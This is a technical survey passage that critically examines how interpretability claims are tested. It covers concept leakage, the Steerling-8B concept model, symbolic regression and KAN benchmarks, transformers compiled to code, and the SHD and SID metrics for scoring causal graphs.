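The simplest way to detect leakage is to round each score to yes or no and check whether accuracy falls. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes this test on data whose concepts had no bearing on the answer. Accuracy was high with the original scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones. Rounding only partly prevents leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the data.

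Other measures compare the information in predicted and true concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck model had a task leakage of 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, had 0.098. This fits the warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that these richer representations tend to leak more. Another design, ECBM, had only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the output depends on the concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested their measure mainly on artificial data and found that its stability varied with the type of classifier used to compute it.

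High concept accuracy is no substitute for these tests. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose task was to recognise men, and which encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Such leakage does not necessarily reduce the model's accuracy, so it is easy to miss.

Researchers can also check whether a score responds only to the relevant part of the input. A wing-colour score should change when someone recolours the wing and stay the same when they replace the background. This check is particularly relevant to Koh's bird data, where the researchers replaced noisy labels with the majority label for each species. A crow whose wings are out of sight is still labelled black-winged, and a network can get its wing colour right by recognising the crow from its beak. An error rate of 3% doesn't show whether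 the network used the wing or recognised the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined models trained on the same photographs and x-rays and, according to Mahinpei and colleagues, showed that the models' scores encode more than the named concepts.

### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model whose every token people can trace to the input, to human concepts and to training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens.

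Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for calling a model inherently interpretable. Three concern causal faithfulness, or whether the explanation is right about the model's variables:

- Nativeness means that the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement means that the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone changes a variable.
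- Validity means that training has prepared the model for such changes.

The other two concern semantic faithfulness, or whether the words are right:

- Interpretation means that each variable's description accurately states what it encodes.
- Coverage means that the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and that the researchers report the rest.

Causal tests alone can't establish that a variable's label is right, because the variable may also encode information that the label leaves out, a problem called leakage. If a variable called "sports" also encodes gender, an explanation can correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, even though the variable's name is incomplete.

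Steerling's concept labels came from language models. One model tagged 44 million short passages, software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and the same model named the clusters. The team removed poor clusters and merged duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts, then added about 130 separately chosen labels for things like tone, for a total of 33,732. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text. A language model rated those labels on passages kept out of the smaller model's training, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. Steerling therefore learned many of its concepts from labels that fit the text fairly loosely.

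### Named concepts, unnamed concepts and the remainder

Steerling's concept module sits just before the final layer and splits the model's internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, and u is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learns on its own. The remainder, e, is h − k − u. Because the final layer is linear, each part's contribution to any token's score can be computed exactly, as in the cardinal example.

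However, the three parts always add up to the original h, so the final layer receives the same state as it would without the split. Replacing the concept scores changes the output only if the remainder is held fixed. If the remainder is recalculated, the output stays the same. Anyone could split an ordinary transformer's state in the same way, along any directions, and those contributions would be exact too. Steerling's advantage over an ordinary transformer therefore has to come from how much the named part carries and how well the names fit, not from exactness.

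A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raised a related worry that training the scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. Madsen and colleagues try to prevent this by randomly dropping parts of the remainder during training and sometimes replacing predicted concepts with labelled ones, which encourages the model to use the named part. But a smaller model they tested still relied on the remainder. When they removed it completely, accuracy on a test of common-sense sentence completion fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%.

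The measure of how much of a prediction passes through the concepts adds the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions, then divides by the total size of the named, unnamed and remainder contributions. It was 0.876 for the base model. Because the measure counts named and unnamed concepts alike, it isn't the share of the prediction that people can understand. If the named concepts contribute 1, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the measure is 7/8, or 0.875, and it stays the same if the named and unnamed contributions are swapped. It also ignores signs, so contributions of +3.5 and −3.5 count as 7 even though they cancel out. The measure therefore can't show how much of Steerling's output passes through named concepts, and the coverage condition depends on that number if coverage is supposed to mean human understanding.

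The design could also allow leakage. Steerling's concept scores are degrees of confidence, as in Mahinpei's experiments. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that training on predicted scores can make them encode extra information, which is why they mixed in labelled concepts. But they phased out the labelled concepts during the last 150 billion tokens of the base model's training so that the model would learn to rely on its own scores. They also penalise overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but the penalty covers only linear dependence, and Mahinpei's experiment with uncorrelated concepts shows why that may not be enough. A useful first test would be to round the named scores to yes or no and measure how much worse the predictions get.

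### The human study

Madsen and colleagues tested the concept names on people in two phases. They drew 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. For each concept w, they listed the words unusually common in passages labelled w, ranked by P(word | w)/P(word). Nine annotators saw only these lists, wrote a name for each one they rated, and judged whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of 303 ratings, 55% were clearly positive, 27% were borderline and 17% were negative. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean that all the variation in ratings came from differences between concepts.

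In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where each name came from and never rated their own.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 | 402 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 | 205 |
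| Deliberately vague filler | 1.62 | 8 |

The distractors make this a much better test than asking people whether a name seems reasonable. In paired comparisons, the language model's name beat an annotator's with a probability of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). Madsen and colleagues also calculate that 20 fully rated concepts would give a more than 99% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. This power calculation assumes that the observed difference is the true one, so it adds little to the confidence interval.

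They say that the study supports their naming method but does not certify every concept, and that some concepts need expert judges. Science accounts for 38% of the library but only ten of the 100 concepts in the sample, so the averages don't describe the library as a whole.

A bigger limit is that the annotators never saw anything Steerling computed. The word lists came from labelled text, so the study shows that the names suit the categories in the training data. It does not test whether the model's variable for a category encodes only that category, which is what the interpretation condition concerns.

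### Interpretability measures and scale

Madsen and colleagues use four measures on the model itself: the contribution of the concept module, its error in predicting concept labels, the linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and how well each named direction matches its name. To measure that match, they find the tokens that the direction makes most likely and have a language model rate how well those tokens fit the name, from 1 to 5.

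| Measure | Better if | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting concepts | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap of named and unnamed parts | lower | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Contribution of the concept module | higher | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Fit of tokens to names | higher | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The error of 0.002 needs a baseline before it can count as evidence that the model detects concepts, because almost every concept is absent from any given passage. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage in its own test. If that rate holds here, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have an error of about 0.0022, which also rounds to 0.002.

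The rating of 3.77 is more informative because it means the tokens mostly fit the name, with some noise. But the judge was the same language model that had named the concepts. Shuffling the names, as Chen did with descriptions of neurons, would show how high the rating can be when names are paired with the wrong directions.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with 10 million to 5 billion parameters to see how the measures change with scale. All four improved with more computation, both in diffusion models and in ordinary left-to-right models that had the concept module. Computation alone explained between half and three quarters of the variation. From the smaller models, they predicted a contribution of 0.915 and a token rating of 3.87 for Steerling. Its actual results on both were slightly worse, but its overlap was lower than predicted.

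Some of the improvement may come from keeping the library the same size as models grow. The 33,732 named directions share 320 dimensions in the smallest model and 4,096 in Steerling, so larger models have more room for each concept. A library that grew with the model could remove that benefit. Even in Steerling, named directions outnumber dimensions by about eight to one, so they can't all be independent. Having more directions than dimensions is what superposition means, although Madsen and colleagues say their design avoids it because each concept has its own direction.

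### Steering as an intervention

Madsen and colleagues also used the named directions for steering, by adding them to the model's internal state as it generated text. A language model rated the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. Before the last stage of the base model's training, steering averaged 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality over 72 random concepts. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt instead gave 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. With neither method, the concept score was 0.03.

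The directions have an effect, which partly answers the forum objection. But for about a third of the concepts, the model's own score stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added the concept's direction. They concluded that training had not prepared the model for this kind of change, so their own validity condition had failed. They then trained the model to respond to steering, and the averages rose to 1.25 and 1.06. The combined score of 1.148 was still no better than the 1.156 for prompting the earlier version, and people can prompt any language model.

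### Comparison with ordinary transformers

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the six averaged about 58%. It was ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was wider after instruction training. On a different set of benchmarks, Steerling scored 33.6% and LLaDA 8B, also a diffusion model, scored 54.7%.

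These models differ in their training data and methods, so the gaps don't measure how much the concept module hurts performance. The smaller models are better evidence because Madsen and colleagues trained versions with and without the module on the same data. The module slightly changed how quickly the loss fell with computation, and there was no sign that it hurt performance more as computation increased.

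They applied all four interpretability measures only to models with the concept module and did not use the matched models to compare interpretability. The results therefore show improvement within that class, but no advantage over ordinary transformers. Two of the measures require the module, but the other two could work on ordinary models. The researchers could fit concept detectors to those models' internal states, using the same labels, and compare the detectors' errors and the tokens that each direction makes more likely. Koh and colleagues made this kind of comparison with probes in 2020.

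Independent tests of Steerling-8B matter more than usual because Guide Labs sells access to it through Clarity, a product launched in June 2026. The paper's last author, Julius Adebayo, is the company's co-founder and chief executive, and he argues for such models in *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024).

Outside tests are scarce. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes experiments on Steerling-8B and an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, in which researchers overwrote Steerling's concept scores with chosen values. According to its title, mechanistic methods cannot correct a language model's errors "despite near-perfect internal representations". The study describes all 33,732 concepts in Steerling's library as medical, although only about 8% are. A failure to correct errors would seriously limit Steerling's usefulness, but the cause could be that the library lacked the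 right concept for a case, that the scores had too little influence on the output, or that the names were wrong.

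## Formulas and programs compared with neural networks

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network still computes each concept score. A symbolic model is a formula or computer program in which every step is visible. People who favour symbolic models argue that anyone can read them, whereas nobody can read a network. But a network is also a formula, with millions or billions of constants, so the claim that symbolic models are more readable has to rest on something other than notation, such as how short the formula is or whether its terms mean anything.

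### Exact recovery and close fit

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a table of measurements, choosing both the operations and the constants. Ordinary regression fixes the form of the formula in advance, for example as a weighted sum, and adjusts only the constants. PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, keeps a population of formulas, changes them at random, and favours those that are short and fit well.

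Scientists usually want the formula to be the law behind the data, so researchers test these programs on data they generated from a known formula. SRBench, a benchmark that La Cava and colleagues published in 2021, counts a formula as an exact recovery if it differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. It separately counts how often R² exceeds 0.999. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average.

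The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose the true formula is x² − y², and x and y are spread evenly between −1 and 1:

| Formula found | R² | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| (x + y)(x − y) | 1 | yes |
| 2x² − 2y² | 0 | yes |
| 2.15 (cos y − cos x) | 0.9995 | no |

The second formula has the right form and only needs its constant refitted. The third, the cosine formula, passes the R² test but fails outside the range of the data. At x = 3 and y = 0, it gives 4.3 instead of the true value, 9. It is also short and readable, but a scientist who read it would wrongly conclude that the quantity rises and falls in waves.

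SRBench has 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without, according to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025). More than 100 of the known formulas are physics equations from Richard Feynman's lectures. By January 2024, *Deep Generative Symbolic Regression* (2024) reported recovering 63.25% of the true equations, compared with 52.65% for the best earlier method.

Programs recover the exact equation less often than they fit the data closely, and the gap depends on the method. *SRCO* (2026) reran three older programs on 120 physics equations. Operon passed the R² test on 58.2% and recovered 39.8% exactly, PySR passed on 43.3% and recovered 36.2%, and a transformer called E2E passed on 15.0% and recovered 2.7%. Recovery also quickly gets harder as equations get longer. In *ERBench* (2026), PySR recovered nearly all equations with one to three operators but only about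 30% overall, and the other five methods recovered almost none.

Exact recovery can also be too strict a test. A formula such as x² − y² + 0.00001x fails, although a reader would learn nearly everything from it. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (Martinek, 2025) gave each problem a list of acceptable forms and stopped the search as soon as it reached one. One package's recovery rate rose from 26.7% to 44.7%. Early stopping may explain some of the rise, since a program that keeps searching can replace a correct formula with a worse one.

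### Formulas that a language model might remember

Many newer systems use a language model to propose formulas, and language models are trained on text that includes textbooks. If the columns are labeled as masses and speeds, the model may write down the formula for kinetic energy without using the data. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built the 239 problems in *LLM-SRBench* to prevent this. For 111 of them, they took a physics equation and solved it for a different variable, much as someone might turn E = ½mv² into v = √(2E/m). They left out any that a language model could solve without data. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, the rate of a chemical reaction might include the usual −kA, where A is a concentration, and an unusual kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

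GPT-4o judged whether each answer had the same form as the true formula, ignoring the constants, and agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems. The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. The best result on the invented equations was 28.1% in materials science but only about 10% in physics. Language models that saw no data got at most 7.2% of the rearranged equations right, so recall alone solves few of them. *A-SR* (2026) warns that some risk of memorisation remains because rearranged equations can keep recognisable patterns.

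By 2026, systems fitted these data far better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, gave a small open language model a library of numerical tools, and it fitted 79.1% of the invented problems to within 1% at every test point. They had developed the tools on the same benchmark, although the system also did well on two others. When they ran the tools in a fixed order without a language model, the tools fitted 77.5% of the problems.

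These scores measure fit, and the form of the formula is much harder to get right. *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports measures of both for the invented problems. The paper's own method uses no language model and no information about what the variables mean. It builds each formula by adding simple terms from a fixed list, such as powers, sines and exponentials.

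| Method | Within 1% on over 95% of test points | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| uDSR | 29.5% | 0.8% |
| PySR | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| LLM-SR | 41.1% | 5.4% |
| SR-Scientist | 63.6% | 7.8% |
| Fixed list of terms | 77.7% | 19.8% |

Even with the best method here, at least 74% of the formulas that fitted the data had the wrong form. The 19.8% is strict in that it counts a formula only if a language model accepted it in all ten judgements. But the judge could set the coefficients of superfluous terms to zero, which is generous because someone reading the formula would still see those terms and might look for a meaning in them.

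Results are better on the rearranged equations. In *Think like a Scientist* (2026), an agent found the right form for 35.1% of them in a single run and 42.3% with the best of three runs. However, the researchers chose the best run by its error on the test data, which a scientist with a new problem could not do.

A reader can easily understand a formula and still learn something false about the world from it. A network that fits equally well is harder to read, but it doesn't suggest a mechanism. The formula has an advantage for predicting the model's output, though this advantage shrinks as the formula gets longer. *SRCO*'s formulas averaged about 33 symbols after simplification.

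### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are an attempt to make neural networks that people can turn into formulas. *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) explains that each connection in a KAN is a learned function of one variable instead of a weight, and that the nodes only add their inputs, with no fixed non-linear step. A person can plot each connection as a curve and, if it looks like a sine wave, replace it with a sine function.

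Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) in 2024 and used examples to support the claim that KANs are interpretable. In two of these examples, one from mathematics and one from physics, the networks helped to rediscover known results. The examples show that people can understand some KANs, but they don't show how often this works on a new problem, or whether an equally small ordinary network would have been any harder to understand.

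Even a tiny KAN can compute the same function in more than one way. To multiply two positive numbers, it could learn logarithms in its first layer and an exponential in its second, because xy = exp(log x + log y). It could also compute u = x + y and v = x² + y² in its first layer and xy = ½u² − ½v in its second. Every curve in both networks is easy to name, but a reader would describe the two networks differently and might not notice that either one multiplies. Size is also a problem, because a single layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 curves.

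Comparisons with ordinary networks have mostly concerned prediction. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found that an ordinary network was slightly but systematically more accurate. However, the two were not matched in size, since the best KAN had far fewer parameters. It also trained faster. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that, among comparisons on solving differential equations, studies that emphasise fairness often contradict each other.

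*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes* (2024) argues that KANs are essentially ordinary networks with more flexible non-linear steps. To make the comparison fair, it gives every neuron in an ordinary network its own adjustable step. This would also be a better baseline for testing interpretability. If people could read those adjustable neurons as easily as a KAN, the advantage would come from having curves to look at, and putting the curves on the connections would make the network no easier to read. Lower prediction error in either kind of network doesn't show which is easier to read.

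### Transformers that convert to code

A formula suits a table of numbers, but for text a program is more natural. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that convert exactly into Python code. They restricted the network in three ways:

- Each layer stores its results as separate named variables instead of mixing them into one long list of numbers.
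- Each attention head compares one variable with another by a fixed rule, such as "find the nearest earlier position that holds the same letter", and either copies a value or counts the matches.
- Each remaining component is a lookup table from a few input values to one output value.

Training starts with a soft mixture of the options for each choice and gradually sharpens it until only one option is left. The program, which serves as the explanation, then computes the same function as the trained network. In this respect it is stronger evidence of faithfulness than any description someone writes afterwards.

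The programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven small tasks, such as reversing or sorting a short list. On finding names in news reports, a program slightly beat a standard transformer, scoring 76.1 against 70.5 on a measure that penalizes both missed names and false alarms. But standard transformers did better on most of the small tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points on the hardest versions of those tasks. A comparison at equal accuracy is therefore possible only on easy problems.

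Friedman and colleagues call the programs easy to interpret and support this with worked examples. In one sorting program of about 300 lines, an attention head attends to a 1 at early positions in the list and to a 4 at late ones, which makes those digits more likely at those positions. A person can follow this rule at once, but it is a rough guess about where digits tend to end up, unlike a sorting method a programmer would write. The researchers acknowledge that larger programs can be complicated and non-intuitive.

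In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) retrained such programs and checked them more strictly. On a task that ranks the values in a list by frequency, the best program got 82.9% of the tokens right but only 16.5% of the complete answers. On addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

One program for counting how often each value occurs in a list scored 100% on the test set, but a logic solver found that the program answered six for a list of seven 4s. Reading the code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had a count of seven. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

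This is good evidence that readable code helps with debugging, although the reading came after the solver had found the error. The exhaustive check did not depend on readability, since anyone could run an ordinary network on the same 335,922 inputs.

The program for ranking by frequency shows that a program can be unreadable as a whole even when its parts are readable. It has more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. One component counted the 4s correctly. Before that count was added, the scores for second place were 15.9 for the value 3 and 15.8 for the value 4. The correct count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program put 4 in second place, with a score of 14.4 to 7.3.

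This mistake comes from the learned weights that combine the counts, so it can't be found by reading the code for counting. Those weights are decimal numbers, like the weights of any network. Lee and colleagues could explain this one answer but did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

### Python programs in place of attention heads

Most people who want to understand a language model can't retrain it under such restrictions. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, instead wrote programs for the attention heads of existing models. They showed a language model which words a head attends to in some simple children's stories, and asked it to write a short Python function that predicts this from the text alone. They collected these functions in a library, then assigned each head the one that matched it best, even if it was written for a different head.

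The match is the overlap between the real and predicted attention weights, calculated by adding up the smaller weight at each position and dividing by the sum of the larger weights. If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one word and 0.2 on another, and the program puts everything on the first, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. An overlap of 0.67 therefore means that a fifth of the attention is in the wrong place. The paper gives two averages for GPT-2, 69% in the main text and 0.61 in the appendix.

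Hayes and colleagues then ran the models with programs in place of the best-matched heads. With 25% of the heads replaced (36 of 144 in GPT-2, 176 of 704 in TinyLlama and 168 of 672 in Llama-3B), they report an average rise of "as low as" 16% in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. On multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with 30–40% of their heads replaced.

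In one control, giving heads programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads, so the content of the programs matters. But in another control, deleting the heads was often almost as good as replacing them with programs. On the multiple-choice questions, deleting heads made little difference until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. In TinyLlama, even perplexity was no better with programs than with deletions for roughly the first quarter of heads. Many of the heads that programs imitate best attend mainly to the first token and contribute little.

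For GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs kept perplexity lower than deletion did at every level tested, which is evidence that the programs capture something the models use. But a program replaces only the computation of where a head attends. Ordinary neural computation still determines what the head copies from that position and how later layers use it.

### Stand-ins that match only on familiar data

A Transformer Program is itself the model, while a program for an attention head only approximates part of one. Such an approximation may agree with the model on the data used to build it but disagree on other inputs, as the cosine formula does with x² − y².

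Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested simplified versions of small transformers trained to match closing brackets to opening ones. They simplified the signals that determine where an attention head attends, a common first step in working out what a head does. When they kept only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied the simplified version would have concluded that the original had learned a cruder rule than it had.

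Another simplification, which forced the head to attend to exactly one position, made the opposite error. It matched the original model on everything except brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. A reader of the simplified version would have trusted the original too much. The researchers also found gaps in models trained to complete Java code when they tested them on other programming languages.

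These results bear directly on the Python programs, which Hayes and colleagues fitted to children's stories and tested for perplexity on the same kind of text. Their multiple-choice questions use unfamiliar text, but scores on them barely change when a head is removed, so they can't show whether a program replaces the head faithfully. Comparing each program with its head on code, foreign languages or nonsense would be more informative.

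### An argument from definition

Some researchers argue that a symbolic model needs no such tests because it is interpretable by construction. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, says a model has "generative interpretability" if it passes through intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without outside tools, and if changing a checkpoint changes the later computation. Yang proposes meeting this definition with neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with symbolic rules. In Yang's example, a customer-service system works out a refund in steps, and a company can inspect and correct the amount before it is paid.

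Yang reports no experiment, so the argument depends on whether the definition's two conditions follow from the design. The second condition can follow, because if the rules calculate the refund from a variable called "item damaged", changing that variable will change the refund. The first doesn't follow, because a neural network has to fill in the variable and might set "item damaged" to true whenever a customer sounds angry. The rules would still be correct and every intervention would work as expected, but the variable's name would mislead readers, as with leakage in concept bottleneck models.

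The risk varies by symbol. The system's later behaviour fixes the meaning of "refund amount", since that is the sum the company pays. "Item damaged" describes the outside world, so only a comparison with damaged and undamaged items can show whether the name fits. Yang's proposal is most convincing for symbols like "refund amount", where it offers a practical benefit that a description written afterwards does not.

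Yang accepts that the neural parts between checkpoints remain opaque, and argues that making everything readable would reduce the model's ability too much. This is a weaker claim than saying people can read the whole model. But even if every checkpoint had an accurate name, someone would still have to understand how hundreds of them interact. The ranking program, which had correct counts but gave wrong answers, shows how hard that can be.

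### People using formulas and code

The studies of learned programs described here rely on examples, code inspection and replacement tests. None reports an experiment in which people used the code to predict what a model would do. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on logistic regression and apartment prices, which used formulas based on weighted sums. Formulas from symbolic regression can contain nested functions and products, which are probably harder to follow.

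An experiment on code would have to prevent participants from running it, since people can run a network too. Researchers could give one group of programmers an extracted program and another an equally accurate ordinary transformer with good analysis tools, then ask both groups to name inputs on which the model will fail. The counting program would be a suitable first case because its list of answers ends at six, which makes its flaw visible. Longer programs, such as the one for ranking, would show how quickly the advantage shrinks as programs get longer.

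## Causal-graph models and the correctness of the graph

A short formula can fit the data and still mislead readers about how the world works. The risk is greater with causal graphs, because each arrow represents a claim about what would happen if someone changed a variable. A causal-graph model computes each variable only from its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Calling such a model more interpretable than an ordinary network may mean that the graph describes the model's own computation, that it describes the world, or that people can use it to reason correctly, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

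Suppose a model counts the umbrellas in a street photograph and uses the count to estimate whether it is raining. Its graph has one arrow, from umbrellas to rain. The graph describes the model correctly by construction, since changing the count changes the estimate. It is backwards as a description of the weather, because rain causes people to open umbrellas, but the model may still be very accurate.

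*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal transparency from causal reliability. A model is causally transparent if its user can understand the causal structure of its decisions, and causally reliable if that structure matches the world. Neither property implies the other, and the paper gives the example of a transparent model whose graph links two concepts that are independent in reality. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) fits neural networks to a graph that someone has to supply, and warns that the resulting explanations are only as valid as that graph. It adds that a dishonest developer could choose a wrong graph to hide a system's bias.

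### Two ways to score a graph

When the graph is unknown, researchers use causal discovery algorithms to try to recover it from data. They usually test these algorithms on simulated data, where they know the true graph.

The older score, structural Hamming distance (SHD), counts the pairs of variables that the two graphs connect differently, so a missing, extra or reversed arrow each counts as one mistake. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, proposed counting wrong conclusions instead. SID counts the ordered pairs of variables for which someone using the recovered graph would miscalculate the effect on the second variable of changing the first. The calculation compares cases that differ in the first variable but have the same values for the first variable's parents in that graph. If the graph shows the second variable as a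 parent of the first, the effect is taken to be zero.

Suppose the true graph is A → B → C. Three variables give six ordered pairs, so the worst possible SID is 6.

| Recovered graph | Mistake | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C, plus A → C | extra arrow | 1 | 0 |
| A → B, with C unconnected | missing arrow | 1 | 2 |
| A ← B → C | reversed arrow | 1 | 3 |

The reversed arrow causes the most serious errors. Because the graph shows B as a parent of A, the user concludes that changing A can't affect B. The user also holds B fixed when calculating the effect of A on C, which hides that effect because it passes through B. The user then mistakes the whole correlation between A and B for an effect of B on A.

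The extra arrow does not increase SID, since it only gives the user an unnecessary variable to hold fixed. Peters and Bühlmann prove that any graph containing all the true arrows scores a perfect 0, however many false ones it also has. A diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables can therefore get the best possible SID while showing almost nothing about which variables matter. SHD would penalize that diagram for each false arrow.

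With the missing arrow, the errors SID counts also differ from those a reader of the diagram would make. A reader would see no arrow into C and wrongly conclude that A and B don't affect it. SID counts those two effects as correct because the calculation recovers them from the data. The two errors it does count are the effects of C on A and on B, which the calculation infers from correlation alone. A reader would correctly conclude that C affects neither. A low SID is thus evidence that a graph suits a statistical calculation, not that people will draw the right conclusions from it.

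Structural intervention distance (SID) isn't a distance in the mathematical sense, because it depends on which graph is treated as the true one. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) shows that averaging the two directions still doesn't make it one. Reporting both scores is safest.

### Different graphs, same data

An algorithm can have unlimited data and still be unable to choose between graphs. Take three variables in which B has a correlation of 0.5 with both A and C, and all relationships are linear. The four ways to connect them through B give only two patterns:

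| Graph | Name | Correlation of A and C | The same, with B held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | chain | 0.25 | 0 |
| A ← B ← C | reversed chain | 0.25 | 0 |
| A ← B → C | fork | 0.25 | 0 |
| A → B ← C | collider | 0 | −0.33 |

The collider is recognisable because its two independent causes become related when their common effect is held fixed. For example, if only rain or street cleaning can wet the roads, and the roads are wet on a day when nobody has cleaned them, it has probably rained. The other three graphs fit the same correlations, so they form a Markov equivalence class. An experiment that changes B would distinguish them, because the change affects only C in the chain, only A in the reversed chain, and both in the fork.

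Without experiments, researchers need further assumptions. Some methods can find the direction of every arrow if the relationships are linear and the random noise doesn't follow a bell curve, or if the noise has the same variance everywhere. Even the equivalence class depends on an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, use an example of this form:

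B = A + noise

C = 2A − B + noise

A and all the noise terms have the same variance. A raises both B and C, but B directly lowers C, and the two effects cancel, so B and C are uncorrelated. An algorithm that used only correlations would find the pattern of a collider and wrongly infer that B and C both cause A.

### Variances that reveal the order

Simulated data can also make the task too easy. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, noticed that in common benchmarks a variable's variance tends to grow along the arrows. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows never form a loop.) If B = wA + noise, then

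Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(noise).

If w = 1.5, and A and each noise term have a variance of 1, then B has a variance of 3.25. If C depends on B in the same way, its variance is 8.3. Sorting the three variables by variance therefore gives the causal order without any learning about causes.

Researchers often drew the weights at random between 0.5 and 2, with either sign, so two thirds of them had an absolute value above 1. As a result, variance tended to increase along directed paths. Reisach and colleagues measured this tendency as the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. That share would be 0.5 by chance, but it averaged more than 0.94 in their simulated graphs.

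They then built a deliberately trivial method that sorts the variables by variance, predicts each from the ones before it, and drops the weak links. On graphs of up to 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-regarded algorithms that had seemed surprisingly good at finding the true graph. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, the trivial method did no better than ordering the variables at random. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise also became much worse. On real data, the variance often depends on the choice of units. Switching from metres to millimetres multiplies it by a million, which shouldn't affect conclusions about cause and effect.

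An even cruder method, which draws an arrow from every lower-variance variable to every higher-variance one, also did well on non-linear data. Its average SID was 7.7 on one set of sparse graphs, where a random order averaged 27.9, and 7.6 on one set of dense graphs, where a random order averaged 59.5. The method can score this well because SID doesn't penalise extra arrows.

### A shortcut that survives rescaling

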